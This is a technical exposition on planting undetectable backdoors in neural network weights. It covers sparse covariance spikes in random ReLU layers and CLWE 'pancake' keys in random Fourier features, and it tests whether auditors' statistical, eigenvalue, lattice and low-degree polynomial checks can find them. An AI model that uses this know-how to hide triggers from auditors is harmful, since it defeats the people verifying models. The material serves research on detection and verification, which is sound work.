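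### A layer with 10,000 inputs

The table gives the strength needed in a layer with d = m = 10,000, leaving out constant factors.

| Test | Strength needed | k = 10 | k = 150 | k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over supports | √(k log(ed/k)/m) | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Coordinate variances | k√(log d/m) | 0.30 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Top eigenvalue | √(d/m) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the trainer plants a spike of strength 0.8. With k = 10, the ten affected inputs have variance 1.08, which is 5.7 standard deviations above 1. Among 10,000 inputs without a spike, the highest estimated variance is usually only about four standard deviations above 1, so the auditor can pick out the affected inputs by sorting the estimates. The top eigenvector of the 10-by-10 table for those inputs then gives the signs of v, so the auditor recovers all of v with very little computation.

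With k = 300, each affected input has variance 1.0027, a rise of a fifth of the sample variance's standard deviation, and the top eigenvalue is close to 4 with or without the spike. The spike's strength of 0.8 lies between the statistical threshold of about 0.37 and the known computational threshold of about 1 in the table.

But the first figure omits a constant that matters at this size. There are about 10⁶⁷⁴ ways to choose 300 inputs and a sign for each. If we multiply this number by the chance that rows without a spike reach a given variance along one such pattern, we find that noise almost never produces a variance above 2.0. The spike has a variance of 1.8, so this count does not guarantee that even exhaustive search would find it. With k = 150, the same count puts the limit for noise at 1.72. The spike's estimated variance is 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.025, so exhaustive search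 would find it. The fast tests above can't be relied on to find it, because the variances of the affected inputs rise by less than 0.4 standard deviations, the spike's excess variance of 0.8 is below the eigenvalue threshold, and k is above √m, where the guarantee for covariance thresholding no longer applies.

Some tests need more computation than the fast ones but less than the full search. Ding and colleagues search only for small pieces of v. If a pattern of ℓ signed inputs matches v on every input, the variance along it rises by θℓ/k, while the best wrong pattern gains about √(ℓ log d/m) by chance. The piece therefore needs about k² log d/(θ²m) inputs. Testing one input at a time is the case ℓ = 1, and the full search is ℓ = k. For k = 150 and θ = 0.8, the formula gives 32 inputs, ignoring constants. This reduces the search from about 10³⁸² patterns to about 10¹⁰², which is still far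 too many to check.

All these figures assume that the honest weights are independent with equal variance. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) constructs other background covariances for which coordinate variances and covariance thresholding both fail. An auditor of a trained layer could easily face this problem, since some inputs may have large weights for legitimate reasons. The paper also gives a fast replacement, which starts from each input in turn, repeatedly multiplies by the sample covariance matrix and keeps only the largest entries. It needs on the order of k² rows, up to logarithmic factors. It also needs the sparse direction to have the largest variance by a clear margin, and a trainer who wants to hide a spike has no reason to make it that strong.

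### The backdoor in a random ReLU network

Goldwasser and colleagues use the spike to backdoor a very simple classifier. Each neuron in its first layer has a random weight vector g and applies ReLU to g·x, where x is the input. The classifier averages the m neurons' outputs and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold τ, and −1 otherwise. Training sets only τ. The dishonest trainer follows the same procedure but draws the weight vectors with a spike along v, which serves as the backdoor key. To activate the backdoor, the trainer adds λv to an input, where λ is the length of the change.

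The average depends on how widely g·x varies from neuron to neuron. If g·x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average after ReLU is σ/√(2π). The construction assumes that clean inputs have length 1, so in an honest layer σ is 1 and the average is 0.399, give or take 0.006 for a layer of 10,000 neurons.

In a planted layer, the variance of g·x is 1 + θ(v·x)². An ordinary input is unrelated to the secret direction, so (v·x)² is typically around 1/d. For d = 10,000 and θ = 0.8, the spike raises the average by less than 0.00002, far below the 0.006 variation that the random weights cause. Clean inputs therefore do not reveal the spike, and the trainer can set τ as an honest trainer would.

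A triggered input is aligned with v and gives a variance of about 1 + λ²(1 + θ). Goldwasser and colleagues require λ to be larger than 1/θ, which is 1.25 here. At λ = 1.25 the average is 0.78, almost twice the clean value, and the classifier outputs +1 whenever τ is close to the values that clean inputs produce. The backdoor can only change a −1 to a +1, because adding λv raises the average.

Most of this increase comes from the longer input, not from the spike. In an honest layer, g·x has a standard deviation equal to the length of x. Adding any vector of length 1.25 at right angles to a clean input lengthens it to 1.6 and raises the average to 0.64, so anyone could push an input over a threshold near 0.4 without a key or a backdoor. But if the network first rescales every input to length 1, an honest layer averages 0.399 whatever direction someone adds, while the planted layer averages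 0.487 for the triggered input. This gap is about fifteen times the chance variation, so the spike still works as a backdoor in this modified network for someone who has the key.

The trigger changes few of the input's coordinates, but the change is large. Goldwasser and colleagues restrict θ to values between 0 and 1, so the condition λ > 1/θ makes the change longer than the clean input. They present the construction as an illustration they did not try to optimise, and only sketch the proof that activation works.

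### Checking the stated parameters

Goldwasser and colleagues state that no fast test can distinguish the planted rows from honest ones when m is of order d, k = d^α with α at most ½, and θ is bounded. They cite Brennan and Bresler (2019), *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*. Goldwasser and colleagues' result about the backdoor itself assumes α is strictly below ½. The coordinate-variance test contradicts their claim that no fast test exists whenever θ is constant.

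To see why, set m = d. An affected input's variance rises by θ/k = θ/d^α. Measured in standard deviations of the estimate, which are √(2/d), the rise is θ·d^(½−α)/√2. The highest estimate among d honest inputs is about √(2 log d) standard deviations above 1. The test therefore succeeds roughly when

θ · d^(½−α) > 2√(log d).

For any fixed θ and any fixed α below ½, the left side grows as a power of d, while the right side hardly grows. When d is large enough, a test that only squares and adds weights therefore has a distinguishing advantage close to 1.

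The required d depends on α. With θ = 0.8 and α = ¼, a few thousand inputs are enough, which covers the layer with 10,000 inputs and k = 10. With α = 0.4, the formula gives about 10¹¹ inputs, more than any real layer has. But k is then about 40 at d = 10,000, well below √m, so an auditor would do better with covariance thresholding. In any case, undetectability is a claim about what happens as d grows, and that claim is false for constant θ.

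Results on sparse PCA agree with this calculation. Berthet and Rigollet's fast tests succeed above a level of order k√(log d/m), which tends to zero when k = d^α with α below ½. For m of order d and θ = d^b, Wein reports that polynomial-time algorithms can recover v whenever b is greater than α − ½. A constant θ means b = 0, so this condition holds for every α below ½, and the auditor can recover the key as well as detect the spike.

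Brennan and Bresler's theorem also does not cover a constant θ with k = d^α and α below ½. They prove hardness in two ranges, assuming that planted clique or a related graph problem is hard, and both ranges require θ to tend to zero as the layer grows. For k below √m, θ can be at most about k/√m. For k above √m, with d at most of order m, θ may shrink slowly. The statement in the 2022 paper is true when θ shrinks fast enough, but it also includes constant θ, for which it is false.

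The trainer can repair the construction by weakening the spike. For k = 10 and d = m = 10,000, θ must fall below about 0.1. Since λ must exceed 1/θ, the trigger is then at least ten times as long as a clean input. In general, its length must grow at least like √m/k, so a sparser trigger has to be longer.

Raising k above √d avoids the growing length. The known fast tests then cannot drive both of their error rates to zero when the spike has constant strength below √(d/m). But the trigger would have to change more inputs, well over 100 in the layer of 10,000, whereas Snoogle's customers were supposed to alter only a few bits of a loan application.

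The sum-of-squares test works here too, so even this version is not undetectable in the cryptographic sense. The spike raises the expected sum by mθ, a shift of θ√(m/(2d)) standard deviations for any k. With d = m and θ = 0.8, the shift is 0.57 standard deviations and the test has an advantage of 0.22. Pooling the sums from a hundred such models raises the advantage above 0.99. Brennan and Bresler's second range requires θ to tend to zero because the test's advantage does not vanish when θ is constant and m is of order d.

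For small θ, the advantage of the sum of squares is about 0.28·θ√(m/d), so it shrinks only in proportion to θ. Counting edges gives the same kind of small advantage in planted clique. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, which plants sparse spikes in pretrained classifiers, assumes only that the advantage of fast tests tends to zero, and only for θ well below k√(log d/m). The 2022 definition requires a negligible advantage. The advantage of the sum of squares is negligible only if θ shrinks faster than every inverse power of d. Since λ must exceed 1/θ, the trigger would then have to grow faster than every power of d.

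## A hidden periodic pattern in random features

The sparse spike and the near-zero direction both change how much a layer's weights vary along a secret direction, which slightly changes the sum of the squares of all the weights. The other white-box backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022 leaves the variance almost unchanged, but makes the values along the secret direction gather in narrow, evenly spaced bands instead of spreading out smoothly.

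### Cosine features

The backdoor is designed for a type of network that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples. Each of m neurons has a weight vector g of d independent standard normal numbers and a random phase b between 0 and 1. For an input x, the neuron outputs a random Fourier feature:

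cos(2π(g·x + b)).

The classifier takes a weighted sum of the m features and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sum's sign. Training adjusts only the m output weights and can use any method for fitting a linear classifier.

Adding a whole number to g·x + b leaves the feature unchanged, and adding a half-integer reverses its sign. The dishonest trainer therefore picks a key s and draws weight vectors for which g·s is always close to a half-integer. Take a neuron with g·s = 7.5, and write u for g·x + b. Adding s to the input changes the feature to

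cos(2π(u + 7.5)) = cos(2πu + 15π) = −cos(2πu).

If u is 0.1, the feature goes from 0.81 to −0.81. A neuron with g·s = −3.5 also reverses sign. Every term of the weighted sum changes sign, so the classifier's answer flips, whatever output weights training produced. The ReLU backdoor could only turn a −1 into a +1, but this one can also turn a +1 into a −1. Adding the key a second time restores the original answer.

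In practice the products are only close to half-integers. If each is off by at most τ, and the output weights form a vector of length 1, the weighted sum can be off by up to 2πτ√m, so an input near the decision boundary might fail to flip. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training leaves the sum for every valid input at least an inverse power of m away from zero, and choose τ small enough to stay within that margin.

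### Gaussian pancakes

The weights come from a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced as a relative of learning with errors (LWE), a problem about noisy equations in whole numbers that underlies much of modern cryptography. A solver receives pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of n standard normal numbers. In the planted case there is a secret direction w of length 1, and z is the fractional part of

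γ(y·w) + e,

where e is a small random error with standard deviation β. In the null case, z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. The solver must decide which case it is. Bruna and colleagues prove this hard for γ of order √n or more, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. The error must not be too small, because a known lattice algorithm finds w quickly when there is almost none.

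Keeping only the vectors y whose z is close to 0 gives a version of the problem without labels, in which the products γ(y·w) all lie near whole numbers. These vectors form a stack of thin parallel sheets, hence the name "Gaussian pancakes". The same proof allows keeping the vectors whose z is close to ½ instead. Goldwasser and colleagues do this and use the vectors as the neurons' weights, with s = γw as the key.

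With n = d, the key would have length 2√d and would change every coordinate of the input. To make the key sparse, the trainer draws pancake vectors in only k dimensions, puts their entries at the same k secret positions in each weight vector, and fills the other positions with ordinary normally distributed numbers. The key then has k nonzero entries and length 2√k, where k can be any fixed root of d. For d = 10,000, k = √d gives a key with 100 nonzero entries and length 20, and k = d^(1/4) gives one with 10 nonzero entries and length about 6.3.

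The proof of hardness then relies only on the k-dimensional problem. That is enough for a result about networks as they grow, but it doesn't show that detection is hard at k = 10, because ten-dimensional lattice problems are easy. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures*, give a proof that also uses the secrecy of the positions. If LWE takes nearly exponential time to solve, γ only has to grow slightly faster than √(log d), which they point out allows smaller undetectable triggers.

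### What averages miss

The bands are symmetric around zero, so the mean of the weights is exactly what it should be. Bruna and colleagues also work out the effect on the covariance. For standard normal weights and small β, the variance along the key differs from 1 by about

8π²γ² · exp(−2π²γ²).

At γ = 0.5, where neighbouring bands are two standard deviations apart, the difference is 14% and easy to detect. At γ = 1, it is two parts in ten million, and an auditor would need more than ten trillion neurons to measure it, even knowing where to look. For the key with 10 entries, γ is 6.3 and the difference is about 10⁻³³⁹. The sum of squares and the top eigenvalue, which can reveal a sparse spike, do not help detect this pattern.

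Examining the weights one at a time does not help either. Suppose the key has ten entries, each +2 or −2, and the auditor looks at only nine of the ten affected weights. The missing weight contributes a random amount with standard deviation 2 to the product g·s. The bands are only 1 apart, so this blurs them almost completely, and the joint density of the nine weights differs from the normal one by at most about one part in 10³⁴. For a single weight, the difference is below one part in 10³⁰⁸. The auditor can see the pattern only by combining all ten weights in the right proportions.

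Bruna and colleagues prove that, for γ of at least 1 and β below 1/32, an auditor who knows the key can achieve an advantage above ½ from a single weight vector. An auditor without the key but with unlimited time can try every candidate. Gupte and colleagues analyse this search when the key's nonzero entries all have the same size. The auditor takes the inner product of each candidate with the weight vectors, one at a time, and discards the candidate as soon as a result falls outside the expected bands.

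With d = 10,000 and k = 100, there are about 10²⁷² candidates. If the bands extend 0.01 to either side of each half-integer, a wrong candidate passes the check for one neuron with probability 0.02, and for 200 neurons with probability 10⁻³⁴⁰. We should therefore expect only the true key and its negative, which works equally well, to pass. A layer with thousands of neurons contains far more evidence than is necessary for the search. The total variation distance is close to 1, so the trainer relies entirely on the auditor not having enough time to carry out the search.

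### From a detector to a CLWE solver

Suppose an auditor has a fast test that separates backdoored networks of this type from honest ones. Someone who has m vectors of unknown origin, either ordinary Gaussian vectors or pancakes, can use the test to find out which they are:

1. Install the vectors as the weights of m neurons and draw the phases at random.
2. Train the output weights on any data set in the usual way.
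3. Give the finished network to the auditor.

These steps are the honest training procedure if the vectors are ordinary Gaussian ones, and the dishonest trainer's procedure if they are pancakes. An auditor who can tell the two kinds of network apart can therefore tell the two kinds of vectors apart with the same distinguishing advantage, and the only extra computation is one training run. A fast detector would thus give a fast solver for the pancake problem, and so for CLWE. For a sparse key, the vectors start with k entries, and scattering those entries among d positions does not require the key either.

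The argument works because the dishonest trainer uses the key only to draw the weights. It holds for any data and any method of fitting the output weights, including methods meant to make classifiers robust to adversarial examples. It also holds when auditors see the training data and the random phases.

Goldwasser and colleagues use the same kind of argument for their ReLU network, but their statement about the underlying problem is false for a spike of constant strength. For the periodic pattern, the parameters are within the range of Bruna and colleagues' theorem. The theorem also implies that every fast test has negligible advantage, so collecting many models from the same vendor would not help an auditor, although it does with the spike.

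### Limits of the backdoor

Like the ReLU backdoor, this one is replicable, since a triggered input and its original together reveal the key. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* suggests that if the backdoor is used repeatedly, someone who keeps input logs might notice the same offset across unrelated inputs.

The construction covers only networks whose first layer keeps the random weights the trainer drew, because small adjustments destroy the pattern, as they do with the near-zero direction. With a key of length 20, random changes of about 0.025 per weight shift g·s by about ½, which is the distance from a half-integer to the nearest whole number. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a similar backdoor could survive further training.

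This is also the 2022 construction in which an efficient outsider can find stronger adversarial examples than the key's owner, an observation that Bogdanov and colleagues credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. One reason the network is so easy to fool is that its features change quickly as the input moves. With honest weights, the features of two inputs at distance r have a correlation of

exp(−2π²r²),

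which is only 0.007 at r = ½. Moving an input by half a unit in almost any direction gives the classifier practically new features, and its answer may well change. An outsider can try several random directions until it does. The owner's key, with a length of at least 2, makes a much larger change. Its special property is that it reverses every feature at once, so the owner succeeds at the first attempt, except on inputs very near the decision boundary.

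### An implementation and its tests

In September 2026, Michael Collins and colleagues published a working version of the backdoor, built with standard numerical software. Their networks had 64 to 128 inputs and 600 to 2,400 neurons, and the keys had 5 to 40 nonzero entries. In the main experiment, with 64 inputs, 1,200 neurons and a key with 10 nonzero entries, the backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate and a clean one was 68.4% accurate. Adding the key flipped 87% of the answers, while adding a random fake key flipped 49%. If each random key independently has about a 50% chance of flipping an answer, someone without the real key would need about two attempts per input on average.

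Across all sizes, the real key flipped 74% to 97% of answers. Collins and colleagues attribute the failures to products too far from half-integers. With narrower bands, the flip rate rose to at least 99.9%.

They then compared backdoored and clean models with six tests. None found a difference at the 5% level in the main experiment:

| Test | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Whether the weights follow a normal distribution | p = 0.39 |
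| Shapiro-Wilk | Whether the weights follow a normal distribution | p = 0.18 |
| Marchenko-Pastur | Unusually large eigenvalues of the weights' covariance | none found |
| Output scores | Distribution of the weighted sums | p = 0.08 |
| Base rate | How often the model gives each answer | p = 0.74 |
| Margin shape | Distribution of the model's confidence | p = 0.31 |

Repeating one test of the weights and one of the outputs at ten combinations of sizes gave no p-value below 0.05 either.

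These results are weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect. The first three tests use individual weights or the covariance, where the pattern's effect is many orders of magnitude too small to measure in a layer of this size, so they would miss it even if a fast algorithm for CLWE existed. Collins and colleagues also ran the tests on pairs of clean models and again found no difference. This checks for false alarms, but it cannot show whether the tests would detect a planted structure. A model with a deliberately detectable pattern would have been a better check.

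None of the tests used a lattice algorithm, although the problem's hardness is based on lattices, and none let an auditor choose queries based on earlier answers. Collins and colleagues say that they chose the sizes for convenience and do not claim that these sizes are cryptographically meaningful.

An auditor can search the smallest case directly. There are 7.6 million ways to choose 5 positions among 64. For each choice, the auditor can guess which half-integers the products of five neurons lie near, solve five linear equations for the key, and check the answer against the other neurons. With the narrower bands, this requires testing about 10¹³ candidates, which ordinary hardware can do.

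## What low-degree polynomials say about fast tests

Tests based on squared weights, eigenvalues or normality can all miss a well-hidden pattern, but an auditor might still invent a better test. Theorists cannot currently rule out every polynomial-time test, but they can rule out the large family of tests that compute a polynomial of limited degree in the weights. If the whole family fails, they take this as evidence that every fast test fails. This low-degree method is one of the most popular ways to predict statistical-computational gaps, although papers from 2025 and 2026 describe problems for which its predictions are wrong.

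### The best polynomial of a given degree

The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats. The sum of squared weights has degree 2. The number of triangles in a graph has degree 3, because a triangle is present when the product of three edge variables is 1. An auditor can use a polynomial f as a test by computing f(w) and flagging the model if the result is above a cut-off. This works well if f is much larger on planted models than it typically is on clean ones.

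Write E₀ for an average under the null distribution and E₁ for an average under the planted one. The low-degree advantage is

Adv_D = max E₁[f] / √(E₀[f²]),

where the maximum runs over all polynomials f of degree at most D. A constant polynomial scores 1, so Adv_D is at least 1, and the excess Adv_D² − 1 measures the signal. Unlike the distinguishing advantage, Adv_D can grow without limit.

The maximum has a simple form. Let L = p₁/p₀ be the likelihood ratio. Averaging f over planted models is the same as averaging L·f over clean ones, so E₁[f] = E₀[L·f]. Now split L into two parts: L_D, the polynomial of degree at most D that comes closest to L in mean square, and a remainder. The remainder has zero correlation with every polynomial of degree at most D, so E₁[f] = E₀[L_D·f]. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(E₀[L_D²]) · √(E₀[f²]), with equality when f = L_D. Therefore

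Adv_D = √(E₀[L_D²]).

The best polynomial is the likelihood ratio L with its high-degree part removed, and the low-degree advantage Adv is the norm of what remains. With no limit on the degree, Adv² becomes E₀[L²]. For the near-zero direction of Bogdanov and colleagues, E₀[L²] is the ratio E[N²]/E[N]² that bounds the total variation distance.

A polynomial strongly separates two distributions if its averages under them differ by far more than its standard deviation under either. Testing against a cut-off between the averages then gives error rates that vanish as the problem grows. Wein explains that if Adv_D stays bounded, no polynomial of degree D strongly separates the distributions. If Adv_D tends to 1, no such polynomial has averages that differ by even a fixed fraction of its standard deviation.

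These statements concern only averages and standard deviations. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) notes that a polynomial could have the same average under both distributions and still reveal the difference through some other feature of its values. Showing that no cut-off on the polynomial's value works is harder. In *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs*, Yu (2026) does so for symmetric polynomials of degree up to order log n in one problem, telling a random graph from one assembled from many copies of a small graph and then slightly rewired.

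### Planted clique, term by term

For planted clique, we can calculate the low-degree advantage by hand. We assign each vertex pair +1 if it is joined by an edge and −1 if not, and write χ_S for the product of these values over a nonempty set S of pairs. In a clean graph, these products have mean 0 and mean square 1 and are uncorrelated with one another, so Adv_D² − 1 is the sum of (E₁[χ_S])² over all such sets S with at most D pairs.

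Suppose the pairs in S form a subgraph with v vertices. If all v vertices are in the clique, every edge of S is present and the product is 1. If any vertex is outside, the product includes at least one fair coin flip and averages 0. So E₁[χ_S] is the probability that all v vertices are in the clique. Under the usual simplification that each vertex joins the clique independently with probability k/n, this probability is (k/n)^v. The subgraph contributes its square, (k/n)^(2v).

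A single edge has v = 2, and there are about n²/2 possible edges, so together they contribute

(n²/2) · (k/n)⁴ = k⁴/(2n²).

For n = 10,000, this is 0.03 at k = 50 and 8 at k = 200. The clique raises the edge count by the square roots of these values, 0.18 and 2.8 standard deviations.

For larger subgraphs, there are about n^v/v! ways to choose v vertices, so each way of connecting them contributes (k²/n)^v/v! in total. The threshold lies near √n because these contributions shrink as v grows when k is below √n and increase when k is above it. With n = 10,000, for example, the ratio k²/n is 0.25 at k = 50 and 4 at k = 200.

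However, the number of ways to connect v vertices also grows with v, and this eventually makes the total contribution rise. At k = 50, subgraphs with three vertices contribute 0.010, those with five contribute 0.006, and those with eight contribute about 0.1. A polynomial that includes all the eight-vertex subgraphs has degree 28, and evaluating it directly means going through about 10²⁷ sets of vertices. This is already close to an exhaustive search, and the degree limit is meant to exclude such polynomials.

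For k = n^a with a below ½, Wein reports that Adv_D tends to 1 for every degree well below (log n / log log n)². This bound is nearly tight, because exhaustive search uses cliques of about log n vertices, which have on the order of log² n edges. For a above ½, degree 1 is enough.

### From degree to running time

A polynomial of degree D in N variables has at most about N^D terms, so an auditor can evaluate one of constant degree in polynomial time. The low-degree method assumes that some polynomial of degree about log n does as well as any polynomial-time algorithm. This cannot hold for every problem, since the determinant of a matrix, for example, has a very high degree but is quick to compute. The method therefore assumes only that fast ways to compute high-degree polynomials do not help with the problems statisticians usually study.

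Eigenvalue tests show where log n comes from. Suppose a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix has all eigenvalues between −1 and 1 if the data are clean, and one eigenvalue of 1.1 if they are planted. The sum of the hundredth powers of the eigenvalues is a polynomial in the matrix entries. For clean data it is at most 10,000, and for planted data it is at least 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The power needed grows in proportion to log n. Wein lists other methods that low-degree polynomials can imitate, including subgraph counts, algorithms on sparse graphs that look only at each vertex's neighbourhood, and many message-passing algorithms. To leave a margin, theorists try to rule out polynomials of degree up to (log n)^(1+c) for some c above zero. For slower algorithms, degree D corresponds, as a rule of thumb, to a running time of about n^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

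Two other families of algorithms serve a similar purpose. A statistical query algorithm has no access to individual samples (here, the neurons' weight vectors), only to approximate averages of functions over them. Under mild conditions, the standard hardness bounds for these algorithms and for low-degree polynomials are equivalent. Sum-of-squares algorithms solve a series of increasingly large convex optimisation problems, and the low-degree method grew out of work on their limits. For cliques, sum-of-squares algorithms are usually used to prove that a graph contains no large clique, which can be harder than detecting a planted one.

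### Bounds for the spike and the periodic pattern

For a sparse spike in a layer with d inputs and m neurons, where m is of order d, Wein gives a bound that matches the best known algorithms. If θ is below √(d/m) by a fixed factor, no polynomial of degree well below k²/d strongly separates weights with a planted spike from weights without one. The bound does not rule out weaker detection, for example by the sum of the squared weights, which is a polynomial of degree 2.

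The bound is modest for layers of realistic size. With d = m = 10,000, k²/d is 2.25 for k = 150 and 9 for k = 300, both below log d ≈ 9.2, the degree used as a proxy for polynomial time. Ignoring constants, the trigger has to involve more than 300 inputs before the theorem suggests that fast tests fail.

The bound for the periodic pattern is far stronger. Suppose the auditor even knows the direction of the key, whose length is γ. When the bands are narrow, the terms of even degree j contribute about

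4 · e^(−μ) · μ^j / j!, with μ = 4π²γ²,

per neuron, and terms of odd degree contribute nothing. This is four times the Poisson probability of j events when the expected number is μ. For a key with ten nonzero entries, μ is about 1,580, so nearly all the signal sits at degrees well above 1,000. Up to degree 100, the contributions of 10,000 neurons add up to less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and hiding the key's direction can only lower the total.

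Since γ² is proportional to k, the number of nonzero entries, the rule of thumb predicts a running time exponential in k. The rule ignores constants in the exponent, which can be large. With five nonzero entries among 64 inputs, μ is 790, yet ordinary hardware can find the key by direct search.

### Hopkins's conjecture

In a 2018 doctoral thesis, Samuel Hopkins proposed exact conditions under which the failure of low-degree polynomials should imply the failure of all fast tests. In the version for graphs, there are three:

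- Under the null distribution, the edges are independent fair coin flips.
- The planted distribution stays the same when someone relabels the vertices.
- Adv_D stays bounded for some D of at least (log n)^(1+c), with c above zero.

We add noise to the planted graph by replacing each edge variable, with fixed probability ε, by a fresh coin flip. Under the conjecture, no polynomial-time test can distinguish the noisy planted graphs from clean graphs with error rates that tend to zero.

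The noise is there because, without it, low-degree polynomials can fail on problems that other fast algorithms solve. For example, an auditor might receive many equations, each giving the sum of three unknown bits modulo 2. Either the right-hand sides are random, or they all agree with one hidden solution. If the equations clearly outnumber the n unknowns, Gaussian elimination quickly shows whether a solution exists, but low-degree polynomials fail until there are about n^1.5 equations. If a small fraction of the equations are wrong, elimination fails too, and researchers believe the problem is hard with fewer than about n^1.5 equations.

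Noise also weakens high-degree terms the most, and those are the terms that low-degree polynomials miss. Chen and Li (2026) explain in *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* that noise multiplies each term of degree j by (1 − ε)^j. When ε is 1%, terms of degree 100 keep 37% of their size and terms of degree 1,000 keep 0.004%.

The symmetry condition excludes plain error-correcting codes. Small groups of symbols in a random codeword can look completely independent, but a decoder that knows their order recognises the codeword despite errors. Shuffling the vertices was supposed to make such decoders useless.

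### Lattice reduction without noise

Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, showed that low-degree predictions can fail badly without noise. In their main example, each sample z is a vector of d numbers with a hidden direction u. The product z·u is exactly +1 or −1, at random, and z is normally distributed in all other directions. Bounds for low-degree polynomials suggest that a fast algorithm needs about d² samples to find u. Their algorithm needs d + 1 samples, so for d = 100 it needs 101 instead of about 10,000.

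The algorithm exploits the fact that d + 1 vectors in d dimensions always satisfy a linear relation. Ordinary linear algebra gives numbers c₁, c₂, … such that Σ cᵢzᵢ = 0. Multiplying this by u gives

Σ cᵢxᵢ = 0,

where xᵢ is the unknown sign zᵢ·u. The auditor now has a single equation with known coefficients, which the signs satisfy exactly. If the coefficients have enough digits, almost no other list of small integers satisfies it, apart from multiples of the right one. The LLL algorithm for lattices finds this list in polynomial time, and solving the equations zᵢ·u = xᵢ then gives u.

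The same method applies to the backdoor in random Fourier features. If every product g·s were exactly a half-integer, twice the product would be an odd integer, and an auditor could recover the key from d + 1 neurons. The low-degree bound for the periodic pattern also covers this case, in which the bands are perfectly sharp, but its prediction there is wrong, so the trainer's only protection is the width of the bands.

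A fairly small width is enough to defeat the method. If the products are slightly off, Σ cᵢxᵢ is no longer zero, and many wrong lists of integers fit the equation equally well. Zadik and colleagues note that the method tolerates only exponentially small errors and fails when they are the size of an inverse power of d. In a layer with thousands of inputs, even rounding the weights to sixteen digits introduces larger errors than the method can tolerate.

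These results do not contradict Hopkins's conjecture, which requires noise. The exact planted clique problem does not meet the noise condition either, since replacing edges at random destroys the clique, yet researchers believe it is hard.

### Two refutations with noise

Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) refuted the broader form of the conjecture, which links every degree to a running time, in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. They hid a noisy code in a graph in a way that lets an algorithm undo the shuffling by brute force.

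A planted graph is built from a random polynomial p over a finite field with about n elements. This polynomial is part of the hidden structure and is unrelated to the polynomials used as tests. About half of the vertices each receive a random point α and the value p(α), both written in binary. A small group of other vertices stores these bits in its edges. The first vertex in the group has an edge to a given vertex if the first bit of that vertex's α is 1, and so on. All remaining edges are random, and a final shuffle hides which vertices are which. For n = 10,000, a field of 16,384 elements needs 14 bits for α and 14 for p(α), so the group has 28 vertices.

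If p has a high enough degree, its values at any moderate number of points are independent and uniformly random. Every set of up to n^(1−6ε) edges then has exactly the same distribution as coin flips, so polynomial tests of degree up to n^(1−6ε) detect nothing. By the rule of thumb, detection should take nearly exponential time.

The test guesses which vertices hold the code, and in what order. For each guess it reads the pairs (α, p(α)) and runs a list-decoding algorithm, which finds every polynomial that passes through enough of the points. With 1% noise and 28 bits per pair, about 75% of the pairs have no errors, so the algorithm finds p when the guess is right. In a clean graph, no guess produces a polynomial that fits so many points. There are n^(O(log n)) guesses, or about 10¹¹² in the example. This number is far below exponential but not polynomial, so the test does not refute Hopkins's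 original statement.

Buhai and colleagues also built a pair of matrix distributions that low-degree polynomials fail to tell apart. A fast test can distinguish them by the largest eigenvalue, even with noise. The eigenvalue rises by only an inverse power of n, so powers of order log n do not amplify the increase enough. This example falls outside Hopkins's conditions because the matrix entries are not independent under the null distribution.

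*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) refuted the original statement of the conjecture. Its counterexample uses a graph in which each vertex i has a hidden point xᵢ, a list of about log n bits. A longer list vᵢ, with about (log n)^r bits for some fixed r of at least 3, contains the values of polynomials of degree at most r in those bits, with all arithmetic modulo 2. Mao chooses the points so that no small group of the longer lists is linearly dependent. Vertices i and j are joined if B(vᵢ, vⱼ) = 1, where B is a random function that is linear in each of its two inputs. Finally, the graph is shuffled.

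Any set of up to about (log n)^(r−1) edges involves only linearly independent lists, so B gives those edges independent random values. Low-degree polynomials again detect nothing at all, but the following test does:

1. Pick about log n vertices as anchors, and √n other vertices.
2. For each of the others, write down its edges to the anchors as bits, and multiply together the bits in every group up to a certain size s.
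3. Put the products for each vertex in a column, and compute the rank of the resulting matrix modulo 2.

In a clean graph, the √n columns are almost certainly linearly independent. In a planted graph, each edge to an anchor is a polynomial of degree at most r in the vertex's hidden point, so a product of s of them has degree at most r·s. Mao picks the sizes so that the space of all such polynomials has far fewer than √n dimensions, so the columns cannot all be linearly independent. A column stays intact whenever noise changes none of its roughly log n bits, and at low noise enough columns stay intact to keep the rank below √n. The test does not need to undo the shuffle, and it runs in time proportional to the size of the graph.

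### Natural problems and restricted theorems

Both refutations rely on a deliberately concealed error-correcting code, so defenders of the method can answer that nobody would come across such graphs by accident. The predictions have held up well for problems that statisticians had studied for other reasons. Chen and Li list planted clique, sparse PCA, community detection, group testing and sparse regression, among others. Nagda and Raghavendra provide firmer support for planted clique by showing that, if the problem is hard at all, no fast test does noticeably better than counting edges, which is a polynomial of degree 1.

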